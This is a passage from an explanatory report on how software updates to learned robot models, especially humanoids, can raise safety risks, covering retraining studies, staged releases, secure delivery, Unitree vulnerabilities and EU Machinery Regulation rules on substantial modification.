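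A more capable robot also has more opportunities to cause harm. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, tested three VLA models on simulated household tasks before and after training them on safe demonstrations. A violation meant, for example, that the arm spilled something, knocked an object over or did the steps in an unsafe order. The overall violation rate is

share of runs in which the robot handles an object × share of those runs with a violation.

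The table gives both shares before and after training. Some of the values for π0 and SmolVLA follow from the other published figures.

| Model | Robot handles an object | Violation when it does | Violation in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41% → 84% | 54% → 21% | 22% → 18% |
| π0 | 56% → 96% | 30% → 25% | 17% → 24% |
| SmolVLA | 33% → 89% | 51% → 42% | 17% → 37% |

Training made all three models safer when they handled something. Total violations still rose for π0 and SmolVLA, because before training these two had often done nothing. A maker could therefore truthfully advertise such an update as safer per task even if customers saw more accidents per day.

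The exact percentages are poor predictors of violation rates on real robots. When Peng and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a real arm, simulated and real violation rates were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.09), although success rates agreed well (r = 0.91). Most of the violations would damage objects rather than injure people.

### Retraining can damage old skills

Training a network on a new task changes weights that earlier tasks also use. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured the effect on real robot arms. They trained π0.5 on five tasks one after the other, then tested the final model on all five. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for completed steps.

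| Task, in training order | Separate model for each task | One task after another | One after another, with old recordings mixed in | All tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100 | 20 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Hang up a cup | 97.5 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Press a button | 100 | 20 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Fold a towel | 52 | 32 | 96 | 92 |
| Push a box | 85 | 85 | 95 | 95 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 | 82.6 |

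Training on new tasks alone destroyed most of the older skills. Mixing in even a small stock of recordings from earlier tasks prevented this. In the last column, the average of 82.6 is close to that of the separate models, but the score for pressing a button fell from 100 to 33.3. If that button were a machine's stop button, the average would hide a serious fault.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports less forgetting. In simulation, large pretrained models forgot almost nothing when training included some old data, and a little extra training quickly restored skills that seemed lost. Without old data, though, they too forgot most of what they had learned. Zhu and colleagues suspect that simulated tests underestimate forgetting, partly because the models may have seen the test tasks during pretraining. Both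 studies support mixing old data into training. A maker that does so is unlikely to release a robot that has forgotten most of its skills, but could still miss a decline in one of them.

Qi and colleagues may have observed such a decline. In their second round of retraining, half of the training samples came from the original demonstrations. The average success rate on six household tasks rose from 29% to 34%, but the rate on one of them, setting mousetraps, fell from 25% to 18%. The drop is only about three runs in 40, so it may be due to chance.

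Training can also damage abilities that the task scores don't measure. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training a vision-language model only on robot movements cut its score on a test of visual understanding from 88.87% to 0.04%. The model could probably still process images but had stopped giving usable answers in words, and it might still have moved the robot well. But a robot that relies on the same network to interpret spoken warnings or written safety rules could lose that ability without any change in its task scores.

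It is also hard to predict which cases will get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six language model updates for questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one got wrong. No single warning sign predicted these questions for every update, and they weren't simply the ones on which the old version had been least confident. Robot models may behave differently, but a maker has little reason to retest only the tasks on which the old model was already weak.

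Some lost skills are more dangerous than others. A robot that can no longer hang up a cup may leave it on the table. It is more dangerous for a robot to forget to put down a heavy load before turning, or to wait until someone has moved their hand. The experiments on forgetting measured task success, not whether careful behaviour around people survives retraining. Release tests can catch some regressions. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), such a test rejected all 12 deliberately damaged versions, though the researchers had made the damage large enough to be obvious.

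### New software can delay a safety task

An update can delay a stop without changing any movement, by using more of a shared computer. On the G1 at Siemens, the program that receives the stop message shares a computer with the balancing controller and normally needs 5 to 20 ms. Ding and colleagues didn't study updates, but a larger model on that computer could fill the memory or occupy the processor. If the program then took 300 ms, a person could walk another 0.45 m. The delay might occur only under heavy load, for instance when the robot enters a crowded room, so a test in an empty laboratory could miss it.

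The 192 ms time limit on the radio link might not help, because the program that checks it also runs on the overloaded computer. A separate safety controller avoids this problem for detection and the decision to stop. But a biped's balancing controller still has to carry out the stop, so it also needs computing time that no update can take away.

### One fault reaches every robot at once

Hardware failures are spread over time. If 10,000 robots each have a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, one of them fails dangerously about every 1,000 hours, and the others keep working. A faulty update gives all 10,000 robots the same fault on the same day. If the situation that triggers the fault occurs once in every 1,000 hours of a robot's operation, the fleet will have ten cases an hour, or about 240 if the maker takes a day to withdraw the update.

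An October 2021 update to Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Beta), shows how this can happen, although it involved cars rather than robots. The update was version 10.3, according to Claims Journal (2021). The details come from Tesla's own account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), held by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

Tesla released the update late on Saturday, 23 October. An error in it could interrupt communication between two chips when a car woke from a standby mode in which one chip had been asleep. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran irregularly and sometimes calculated false speeds for other vehicles. As a result, cars gave false collision warnings or braked without cause, which could cause a rear-end collision.

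The first complaints arrived the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it. On affected cars, Tesla switched off the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to an earlier version, or did both. It released a corrected version on Monday, 25 October, and decided the next day on a formal recall of 11,728 cars. It had received 39 reports that were or might be related to the problem, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

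The case supports both sides of the argument about unrestricted updates. The remote connection spread the fault overnight, but it also let Tesla correct it within two days, and every affected car had the fix by 12 November. The fault appeared only after a particular sequence of events, so testers could easily have missed it. It began in the communication between chips but triggered a safety function meant to protect people.

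Tesla's emergency measure would be harder to copy on a humanoid. A car without automatic emergency braking still has a driver who can brake. If a maker switched off person detection on a humanoid that works without a fence, the robot might hit someone before anything stopped it. The maker would probably have to take the whole fleet out of service instead, after bringing each robot into a posture it can hold without power.

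The best-known robot incidents of 2026 aren't comparable, because each either seems to have involved a fixed routine or has no published cause. Outsiders would also have trouble recognising a faulty update, because a video doesn't show which software version the robot was running or when the maker last changed it.

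## How can an update be tested, released and reversed?

A maker can limit the harm from a faulty update by releasing it in steps. Each step can reveal faults that the previous ones missed.

| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the change | parts that need fresh evidence | side effects on parts that look unchanged |
| Trace its effect on the safety case | safety claims that rest on a changed part | dependencies that nobody wrote down |
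| Test in simulation | frequent errors across many scenes | errors in contact, friction and timing |
| Test on hardware | longer stops, harder contacts, lost skills | rare failures and unfamiliar places |
| Run without control | crashes, delays and odd commands in real use | what the commands would have caused |
| Release to a few robots | faults that appear within thousands of hours | faults that appear once in a million hours |

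### Which safety claims does the change affect?

The maker first lists every part that differs from the old version. For minor changes, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends targeted regression tests, which check that the robot can still do what it did before. If an update changes the robot's core behaviour, its physical capabilities or people's exposure to hazards, the paper recommends evaluating the system again. New weights can change core behaviour even if no other file changes, so the maker should treat them as a major change until tests show otherwise.

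The next step is to check the safety case, the documented argument that the robot is safe enough for a stated use. For the humanoid whose light curtain stands 1.41 m away, that distance depends on a stopping time of 0.8 s, which engineers measured with one version of the balancing controller. If the safety case links the distance to that version, installing a new controller prompts a new measurement. If it lists 0.8 s as a fixed property of the robot, a new controller could take longer to stop the robot, and nobody may notice that the curtain is now too close.

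*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a partly automated way to recheck safety claims after an update. Engineers mark in advance the claims whose evidence is incomplete or needs monitoring, and check those first after the update. Software repeats the low-effort checks, while people review complex or high-impact claims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds a comparison of each version with the previous one, and dated evidence that engineers can trace to earlier versions. Such methods can also raise false alarms, and *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) cites one that relies on people to remove them.

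### How much can tests before release show?

Simulation allows thousands of trials, but its value depends on how well it matches reality. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) develops confidence intervals that combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), combining the two can save up to a quarter of the hardware trials when their results agree closely, but saves none when the results are unrelated. Peng and colleagues found that simulated and real results agreed closely on success rates but almost not at all on safety violations. Simulation may therefore save far fewer hardware trials when a maker measures safety than when it measures skill.

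Hardware tests are usually small, often 10 to 60 trials according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that even 20 successes in 20 trials only show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least 83.2%, so the robot could still fail about one time in six. Comparing two versions is harder. In an example from *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, one version scores 18 percentage points higher after 20 trials each, but there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that it is the worse version. One research team runs 50 hardware trials per task, version and condition, without telling the testers which version they are running. Testing two versions on ten tasks under one condition this way takes 1,000 trials.

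Detecting a difference takes fewer trials with graded scores than with pass-or-fail results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case where graded scores revealed a difference after 18 trials instead of 80. To test safety, a maker can record stopping time, peak force and the smallest distance to a person. An increase in stopping time from 0.8 to 1.2 s would probably show up within a few dozen stops, long before anyone could detect a change in how often the robot falls.

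To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one stop in 1,000 ends in a fall, the maker needs about 3,000 stops without a fall. At two minutes per stop, ten robots could do this in ten hours, so the maker could run the test for every update. However, if a robot stops once an hour, one fall per 1,000 stops is still far too many for PL d. The calculation also assumes that the stops are independent, and 3,000 stops on the same smooth floor provide little evidence about how often the robot would fall on a rubber mat.

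The maker should also count unsafe successes, in which the robot completes the task but breaks a safety limit. Suppose the old version completes 90 of 100 tasks and stops safely in the other ten. The new version completes 97 but hits someone's hand in five of them. The success rate rises from 90% to 97%, and the safe-success rate, the main measure that Yang and colleagues propose, rises from 90% to 92%. Because both rates improve, the maker would see the five blows only in a separate count of unsafe successes.

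### Running the new model without control

Next, the maker can run the new model on working robots while the old one still controls them. The new model receives the same camera images as the old one, and the robot records the new model's commands without carrying them out.

This works best for networks that detect people. Whether someone was standing in the doorway doesn't depend on the network's output, and later images often settle the question. It is less useful for the task model. If the old model turned left and the new one would have turned right, the recording doesn't show what would have happened on the right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a safety monitor in a driverless car. A safe outcome after the monitor brakes doesn't prove that braking was necessary.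 Analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, and their conclusion depends on the simulation.

A balancing controller gains least from such a trial, because its commands only make sense for the posture that its own previous commands produced.

The logs must distinguish a missed person from a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad show that records without such detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously. The second model must also run on its own computer, or later on recordings, so that it doesn't delay a stop.

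### Why a monthly update outruns the evidence

It takes about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the dangerous failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day would reach that total in 188 days. A single dangerous failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or almost 300 days.

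In a 30-day month, the same fleet collects 480,000 hours. If the maker updates the model every month and restarts the count each time, it can never show a rate below about 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is PL b. It would need about 6,250 robots to collect 3 million hours before the next update. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that confidence in very low failure rates for driverless cars may likewise require an infeasible amount of failure-free driving.

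### Releasing to a few robots first

A staged release can't prove this, but it limits the damage from serious faults. The hours in the table are cumulative across stages and based on 16 working hours a day.

| Stage | Total hours | Highest failure rate still plausible if none occurs (95%) | Chance of having seen a fault with a rate of 10⁻³ per hour | Same for 10⁻⁵ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
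| 10 robots for a week | 1,120 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 67% | 1% |
| 100 robots for two weeks | 23,520 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | over 99% | 21% |
| 1,000 robots for 30 days | 503,520 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | over 99% | 99% |

If an update has a fault that causes one dangerous failure per 1,000 operating hours, ten robots would have about one such failure in the first week. If all 1,000 robots received the update at once, they would have 16 on the first day. A fault 100 times rarer would probably go unnoticed in the first two stages. The first robots to receive the update should also work at varied sites, since testing it on ten robots in one warehouse would not reveal a fault that only appears on stairs.

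Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues in which the pace of a release depends on evidence from safe operation. At each stage, the maker calculates how confident it can be that the fleet will run without failure for a limited time ahead, and that confidence gradually rises as the fleet operates safely.

Before the release starts, the maker should write down what would stop it. A single fall near a person, a contact above the force limit or a stop longer than the light curtain allows should be enough to halt the release. Near misses, unexpected stops and corrections by staff are more frequent warning signs. If the old version has one near miss per 100 hours, ten robots would have about 11 in a week. If the maker halts the release at 20 near misses in a week, an unchanged rate would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a doubled rate would stop the release about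 72% of the time.

The maker also needs to decide in advance how often it will check the results. If it checks every evening and widens the release as soon as the figures are good enough, it will sometimes act on results that were good only by chance. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that accounts for repeated checks and needs up to 32% fewer trials to compare two robot models.

### When does old evidence still count?

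If an update changes only the learned model, the failure rates of the laser scanner, safety controller and brakes still apply as long as the new model doesn't use them differently, for example by braking so often that the brakes wear out sooner. The old model's failure-free hours are harder to reuse, because the robot must do similar work in similar places and there must be good reason to believe that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one.

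*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much such a belief strengthens a safety claim. In its example, a driverless car moves from winter to summer conditions, and the share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. On this basis, the paper assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. It also assumes 80% prior confidence that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season. It then calculates how confident an assessor can be that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000.

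After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the answer is 84.4% without winter evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. In this example, the 1,000 old winter scenarios replace about 120 new summer ones. More winter scenarios add little because the starting assumptions limit how much they can help.

The car's software doesn't change in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier studies that apply similar methods to improved vehicles, but those studies also have to assume an improvement. No equivalent of the weather statistics exists for a retrained robot model. Because a better average can hide a decline in a single skill, the maker would have to compare the versions in each safety-relevant situation, which requires much of the testing it hoped to avoid.

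### Secure delivery and the way back

To reverse an update quickly, a robot needs a complete copy of the old version in separate storage. It can restart from that copy if the new version fails its self-tests or the maker withdraws it. The copy has to include the safety parameters that match the old version, and the maker should test switching back before releasing the update.

The connection that delivers updates also gives attackers a possible way in. Makers can digitally sign each update with a secret key, and the robot uses the matching public key to check that the update came from the maker unaltered. If the check fails, the robot rejects the update. Secure boot also checks the software's origin and integrity at start-up. A chip checks the first program before running it, and each program then checks the next.

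An attacker could still send a genuine but old package with a known weakness. To prevent this, the chip can store a minimum version number that it can raise but never lower. However, this can also stop the maker from reversing a bad update. Suppose version 12 closes a security gap in version 11 but makes the robot fall more often. If the chip accepts version 11, an attacker can reopen the gap, but if it doesn't, the maker can't restore the safer movements.

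One solution is to deliver the security software and the robot models in separate packages, so the maker can restore the old balancing controller and keep the security fix. Another is to release the old controller and the fix together as version 13. No robot has run the old controller with the fix before, so either way the maker should test the combination before releasing version 12. The maker could also wait to raise the minimum number until the staged release is over, but that leaves the gap open for weeks.

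### Weaknesses in Unitree robots

In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a weakness in the wireless set-up of Unitree's Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and its G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), a nearby attacker could take complete control of a robot, and the attack could spread to other robots within range. The attacker could also prevent the owner from installing later updates. In the Siemens experiment, the G1's main computer also handled the stop command, so someone who controlled that computer could probably disable the stop.

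The researchers contacted Unitree in May and went public after it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that in April, after researchers found a weakness in the older Go1, the company said its newer models, including its humanoids, were more secure and unaffected by that problem.

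According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, outsiders could alter Unitree's update packages and the robots would still accept them as genuine. In February 2026, this seemed to affect all of Unitree's current models, although there was no publicly documented way to do it without the owner's knowledge. In August, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more weaknesses in the G1 EDU. According to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026), Unitree had reportedly closed a related gap in its cloud service, but nobody had publicly confirmed a fixed version of the robot's software at the time.

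These cases don't show that other makers' robots are more secure. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security company Alias Robotics told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable.

### When may a robot install an update?

Installing an update usually restarts the affected software, but a standing biped can't wait for its balance software to restart. In the simple balance model, an uncorrected lean of 1 mm grows to 30 cm in less than two seconds. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping any physical action halfway can also create risks. A robot that restarts while holding a hot pan may drop it, or the new model may resume with no record that the hand is full.

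The robot can download an update while it works. Before installing it, the robot should put down its load, move away from people and take a posture it can hold without power. After the restart, it should check its versions and settings and perform a test stop before anyone comes near.

The same conditions apply when the maker reverses an update. This is especially awkward when the balancing controller is faulty, because the robot has to sit down before it can restore the old controller, and it has to use the faulty one to do so. Staff may need to keep people away or support the robot with a hoist.

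### What operators need, and what makers publish

Before an update is installed, the company that uses the robot needs to know which parts will change, how stopping time and reach will change, and which new skills the robot will have. It also needs the right to postpone the update until it can check the site. If the old version is dangerous, the company should keep the robot switched off during the delay.

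For each robot, the operator should record the versions of the models, controllers, safety parameters and firmware, with the date of every change. Yang and colleagues recommend that logs also include the task, the commands and the timing, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. Version records also help owners tell whether a known attack applies to their robot. Laflamme's attack, for example, worked on G1 EDU software up to version 1.5.2, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

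An early update to Boston Dynamics' quadruped Spot shows why the operator may have to repeat the site's risk assessment. In version 1.0, Spot lost power immediately if its software emergency stop lost contact. From version 1.1, according to Boston Dynamics, users could set the robot to try to sit before it lost power. This should reduce falls, but the motors stay on for longer. If sitting takes 2 s, a person walking towards the robot covers another 3.2 m. A factory can measure this and move its barriers, but a household can't be expected to, so the maker of a home robot has to do this work before release.

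Boston Dynamics publishes some of the information an operator needs. Its *Spot Release Notes* list incompatible changes and known problems for each version, including some problems that the company discovered only after an earlier release. Customers could download version 3.2 themselves and choose when to install it. The company also tested a new door-opening skill with 18 customers, whose robots opened 2,500 doors, according to The Robot Report. If none of those openings was dangerous, the trial would show a rate of dangerous openings below about one in 830.

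In November 2026, the Chinese maker Noetix updated its humanoid Bumi to dance to music, follow group commands from the cloud and start a storage sequence by itself when the battery falls below 5%, according to Gasgoo's *Noetix Robotics Rolls Out OTA V3.2.0 Update for Bumi Robot* (2026). The last two functions matter for safety because one wrong command could now move several robots, and a robot may start moving when nobody expects it. The announcement mentions no tests, stopping times or staged release. Neither company appears to publish failure rates for each version or the criteria for withdrawing an update, so a buyer who wants this information should ask for it in the purchase contract.

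## When does EU law require a new assessment after an update?

Visitors and children who meet a humanoid can't negotiate for test results and version records as the company buying it can, so their protection depends on what the law makes the manufacturer check. In the EU, the main rules will come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Robots sold lawfully under the directive before that date may stay on the market.

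Before selling a machine, its maker must carry out a conformity assessment, declare that the machine meets the safety requirements in Annex III, and attach the CE mark. For the categories in Part A of Annex I, the assessment must involve a notified body, an independent testing organisation approved by a member state. Humanoids aren't on the list, so their makers may generally assess them alone. The main exception is a robot with a "self-evolving" safety system. A new assessment after an update will therefore often mean that the maker repeats its own analysis and declaration without an outside check.

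### Four conditions for a substantial modification

A robot already in use needs a new assessment if someone makes a substantial modification to it. Under Article 3(16), an update has to meet four conditions to count as one:

1. It changes the robot, physically or digitally, after the robot has gone on the market or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
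4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or additional measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

Anyone who carries out such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified robot, including the assessment and the declaration. Private individuals who modify their own robots for personal use are exempt.

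The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* calls the definition clearer than the old rules, which left makers, installers and national experts to judge for themselves which changes needed a new CE mark. The definition is probably clearer for a press that gets a new guard, but its fourth condition produces some odd results for software.

### A new skill, a faster gait and another company's model

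Suppose a maker sells a humanoid that can't yet climb stairs. Its risk assessment already covers stairs up to a stated height, the load the robot will carry on them and the safety functions it will need. If the maker sends a stair-climbing update six months later, the update isn't a substantial modification, because the maker planned it.

Suppose engineers raise the robot's walking speed from 1 to 1.5 m/s after the sale. If it reacts and brakes as quickly as the walking humanoid in the earlier separation example, the distance it must keep from a person grows from 2.56 m to about 4.0 m. The faster gait therefore increases the risk. If nobody planned the change, whether it requires a new assessment depends on what added protection the robot or its workplace needs.

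| What the faster gait requires | Does it meet the fourth condition? |
|---|---|
| A longer distance setting for a scanner that already sees 5 m | Probably not, because nobody adds a device |
| Moving an existing light curtain further away | Probably not, for the same reason |
| A second scanner, because the first sees only 3 m, and new programming in the safety controller | Yes |
| Wider feet to keep the robot from falling | Yes |

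The condition depends on what the change requires, so a maker can't avoid the assessment by leaving out a scanner that the robot needs. But on a literal reading, it misses one of the more dangerous kinds of update. The new balancing controller in the earlier example takes longer to stop the robot, so the factory has to move its light curtain back. Because the factory adds no device and the safety control system stays the same, the update isn't a substantial modification, even though someone could be hurt if the curtain stays where it is. An authority might argue that the new controller needs an additional measure for stability, but the definition doesn't say whether software can be such a measure.

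In the third case, an installer replaces the humanoid's task model with another company's model, which enables the robot to open boxes with a knife. The robot's maker didn't plan this change. If the knife requires an extra sensor and a change to the safety controller, the installer legally becomes the manufacturer and has to assess the robot, possibly without the original maker's test data.

Importers and distributors face a lower threshold. Under Article 17, they take on the manufacturer's duties as soon as they modify a product on the market in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the change requires no new guard. A private owner who downloads the knife model at home is exempt, and the regulation doesn't say whether a company that only supplies a model "carries out" the modification, so possibly nobody has to reassess that robot.

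### Can a maker's own update be unplanned?

On a loose reading of Article 3(16), a maker's own updates could never be substantial modifications, because every update it sends is planned in the ordinary sense of the word. The rule would then apply only to changes made by others. The text gives this reading some support, since it sets no date by which the maker must have planned an update, and Article 25 refers to "the manufacturer or the natural or legal person referred to in Article 18" as if the two were always different.

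On a strict reading, a plan counts only if the maker had it before the sale and included it in the original assessment. Annex III requires that assessment to cover hazards foreseeable at the time of sale that arise from the intended evolution of a self-evolving machine. If a later plan also counted, a maker could easily avoid this duty. The Commission's Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product rules, also considers whether a change was foreseen in the initial risk assessment. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has a similar definition that expressly mentions changes planned in the initial conformity assessment. The Machinery Regulation lacks those words, so the comparison can be used to support either the strict reading or a looser one.

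The strict reading fits the purpose of the law better, because a bystander faces the same danger whether the manufacturer or someone else wrote the new software. It also requires a plan specific enough for an engineer to identify the hazards. "New household tasks" is too vague for that, whereas "carrying closed containers of up to 5 kg upstairs at no more than 0.5 m/s" is specific enough to assess.

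Even on the loose reading, every robot the maker sells after the update must, under Article 10, meet the legal requirements when running the new software, so the maker needs a current assessment for those robots. Article 10 also requires the maker to immediately correct, withdraw or recall any robot already sold that it has reason to believe doesn't comply, and to inform the authorities if the robot endangers people. The loose reading does remove the duty to reassess the existing fleet before the update goes out, when an assessment would be most useful.

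Official guidance hasn't settled the matter. By April 2026, the group drafting the guide to the regulation had held two meetings on substantial modification and reported "slow progress", according to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026). The guide also won't be binding, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). At that meeting, the European Trade Union Institute wanted the guide to clarify an ambiguous rule on seat belts, but member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text. Courts would do the same when interpreting the word "planned".

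### What Annex III requires of the software

Annex III contains several requirements that affect updates whether or not they are substantial modifications.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical software and data | The maker identifies them and protects them against accidental or deliberate corruption |
| Installed software | The robot can show at any time which software it needs to operate safely |
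| Changes | The robot collects evidence of any change to its software or configuration |
| Safety software uploaded after the sale | A log of versions covers five years after each upload |
| Safety-related decisions by software in self-evolving machines | The data remain available for one year |
| Learning | Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules if this could create a hazard |
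| Tasks of self-evolving machines | The control system keeps the robot within its defined task and movement space |

The second row should help accident investigators. A biped needs its balancing controller to operate safely, so the robot must be able to show that controller's version. The five-year log is narrower because it covers only "safety software", and a maker could argue that this doesn't include a task model. Both the log and the decision data serve only to prove compliance to an authority that gives reasons for its request. These rules don't give an injured person a right to see either.

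Makers must also ensure that errors in the control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations. No maker can guarantee this for a learned model. Where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, Annex III requires only that the maker come as close to it as possible. Makers will be expected to come closer as methods improve. If a reliable way to verify a balancing controller appears by 2030, a humanoid sold then may have to meet a stricter standard than one sold in 2027.

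### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

Part A of Annex I covers machinery with a built-in system that ensures a safety function, uses machine learning and shows "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A network that detects people and triggers a stop ensures a safety function, but a task model that only chooses movements doesn't, so the task model falls outside this category even if it keeps learning. A learned balancing controller is harder to classify because it normally only keeps the robot upright but also has to carry out the protective stop.

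Most of these networks don't learn while they work, because their weights stay fixed from one release to the next. On a narrow reading, such a network isn't self-evolving, because its responses don't change by themselves. If every trained network counted, the word "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning". The drafting history also supports this reading, since the Commission's 2021 proposal listed AI systems that ensure safety functions and didn't require them to evolve.

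The argument for a broader reading is that the danger doesn't depend on when the learning happened. Article 6 names uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technologies as one reason to put a category in Part A, and a frozen network creates much of the same uncertainty. A maker may also retrain the model every month on recordings from its own robots, so the fleet's behaviour keeps evolving even though each release is fixed.

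The narrow reading fits the wording better. A robot that adjusts its own safety network while it works clearly belongs in Part A. A system that retrains and installs such networks without anyone approving each version probably does too. But a humanoid's frozen network for detecting people may need no outside assessment, although its failure rate is very hard to establish. The rules are somewhat stricter if a company sells the detector separately as a protective device. The detector then falls under Part B, and the company may assess it without an outside body only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

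According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), notified bodies assess only the embedded self-evolving system, not the whole machine. An inspector could therefore approve a humanoid's person detector without examining whether the robot falls over when the detector stops it. A type-examination certificate, which confirms that a notified body has approved a design, lasts at most five years. During that time, the maker must tell the notified body about any change to the approved design that may affect compliance. A maker that updates its model every month would have to decide whether to report each of 60 versions over five years.

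### Could a home humanoid count as a household appliance?

These rules apply only if the robot falls under the Machinery Regulation. Article 2(2)(p) excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" if they come under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A humanoid with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so it is excluded if it also counts as a household appliance intended for domestic use.

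The regulation doesn't define "household appliance". A maker could argue that a robot that loads the dishwasher and folds laundry is one, just as a robot vacuum cleaner is. But such a robot could drop a pan on someone or fall on them from standing height, which a vacuum cleaner can't do. The regulation is also clearly meant to cover some consumer products, since it requires paper safety information for machines that non-professionals may use. The exclusion depends on the intended use, and a maker that sells the same model to hotels or warehouses can hardly claim that it intends the robot for domestic use.

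Courts don't appear to have decided whether the exclusion applies to humanoids. If it did, the maker would still have to protect people's health and safety under the radio equipment rules. But those rules have no equivalent of Annex III's requirements for self-evolving behaviour, so home robots used around children would face less specific rules than factory robots. A cautious maker would follow the Machinery Regulation anyway.

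### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed

A robot with an AI safety system was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain safety components of machines, were to apply from August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission must add the relevant requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

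Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists what these rules must reflect, including risk management, data requirements, documentation, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. The last two are the most useful for updates, because a maker would have to track how its AI system performs after the sale and report serious incidents. That could reveal a faulty version sooner than videos do.

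The list omits a useful rule in the AI Act, which requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification and defines that term more clearly, by reference to the initial assessment. Regulation 2026/1744 doesn't oblige the Commission to carry this rule over. The Commission must reflect the AI Act's article on quality management, which requires procedures for managing modifications, but whether a robot needs a new assessment may still depend on Article 3(16).

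The new rules may also cover fewer robots than their subject suggests. The July regulation confirms that an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, and a humanoid's balancing controller fits that description well. But to be high-risk, the system must also belong to a product that needs a third-party assessment. If a frozen network doesn't count as self-evolving, a humanoid that uses one usually needs no such assessment, so its balancing controller wouldn't be high-risk.

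Parliament and the Council justify the move by the risk of overlap between the two laws and the specific nature of machinery. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a single manufacturer should no longer need one assessment for the AI component and another for the complete machine. Many position papers sent to the European Commission also asked for a delay to the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity provisions until they could be aligned with the Cyber Resilience Act. In April, the Commission foresaw no delay and gave priority to a standard for protection against corruption, which the standards bodies hoped to publish in October.

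Workers and consumers have reason to be less satisfied. The Machinery Regulation will apply for more than 18 months before the new AI requirements must apply, and during that time companies may put the first humanoids to work without barriers. Nobody can yet judge how strict the requirements will be. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than drop them, but that the effect depends on the delegated acts. The overlap may also have been smaller than the argument for the move implies, since another recital of the same regulation describes the AI Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it.

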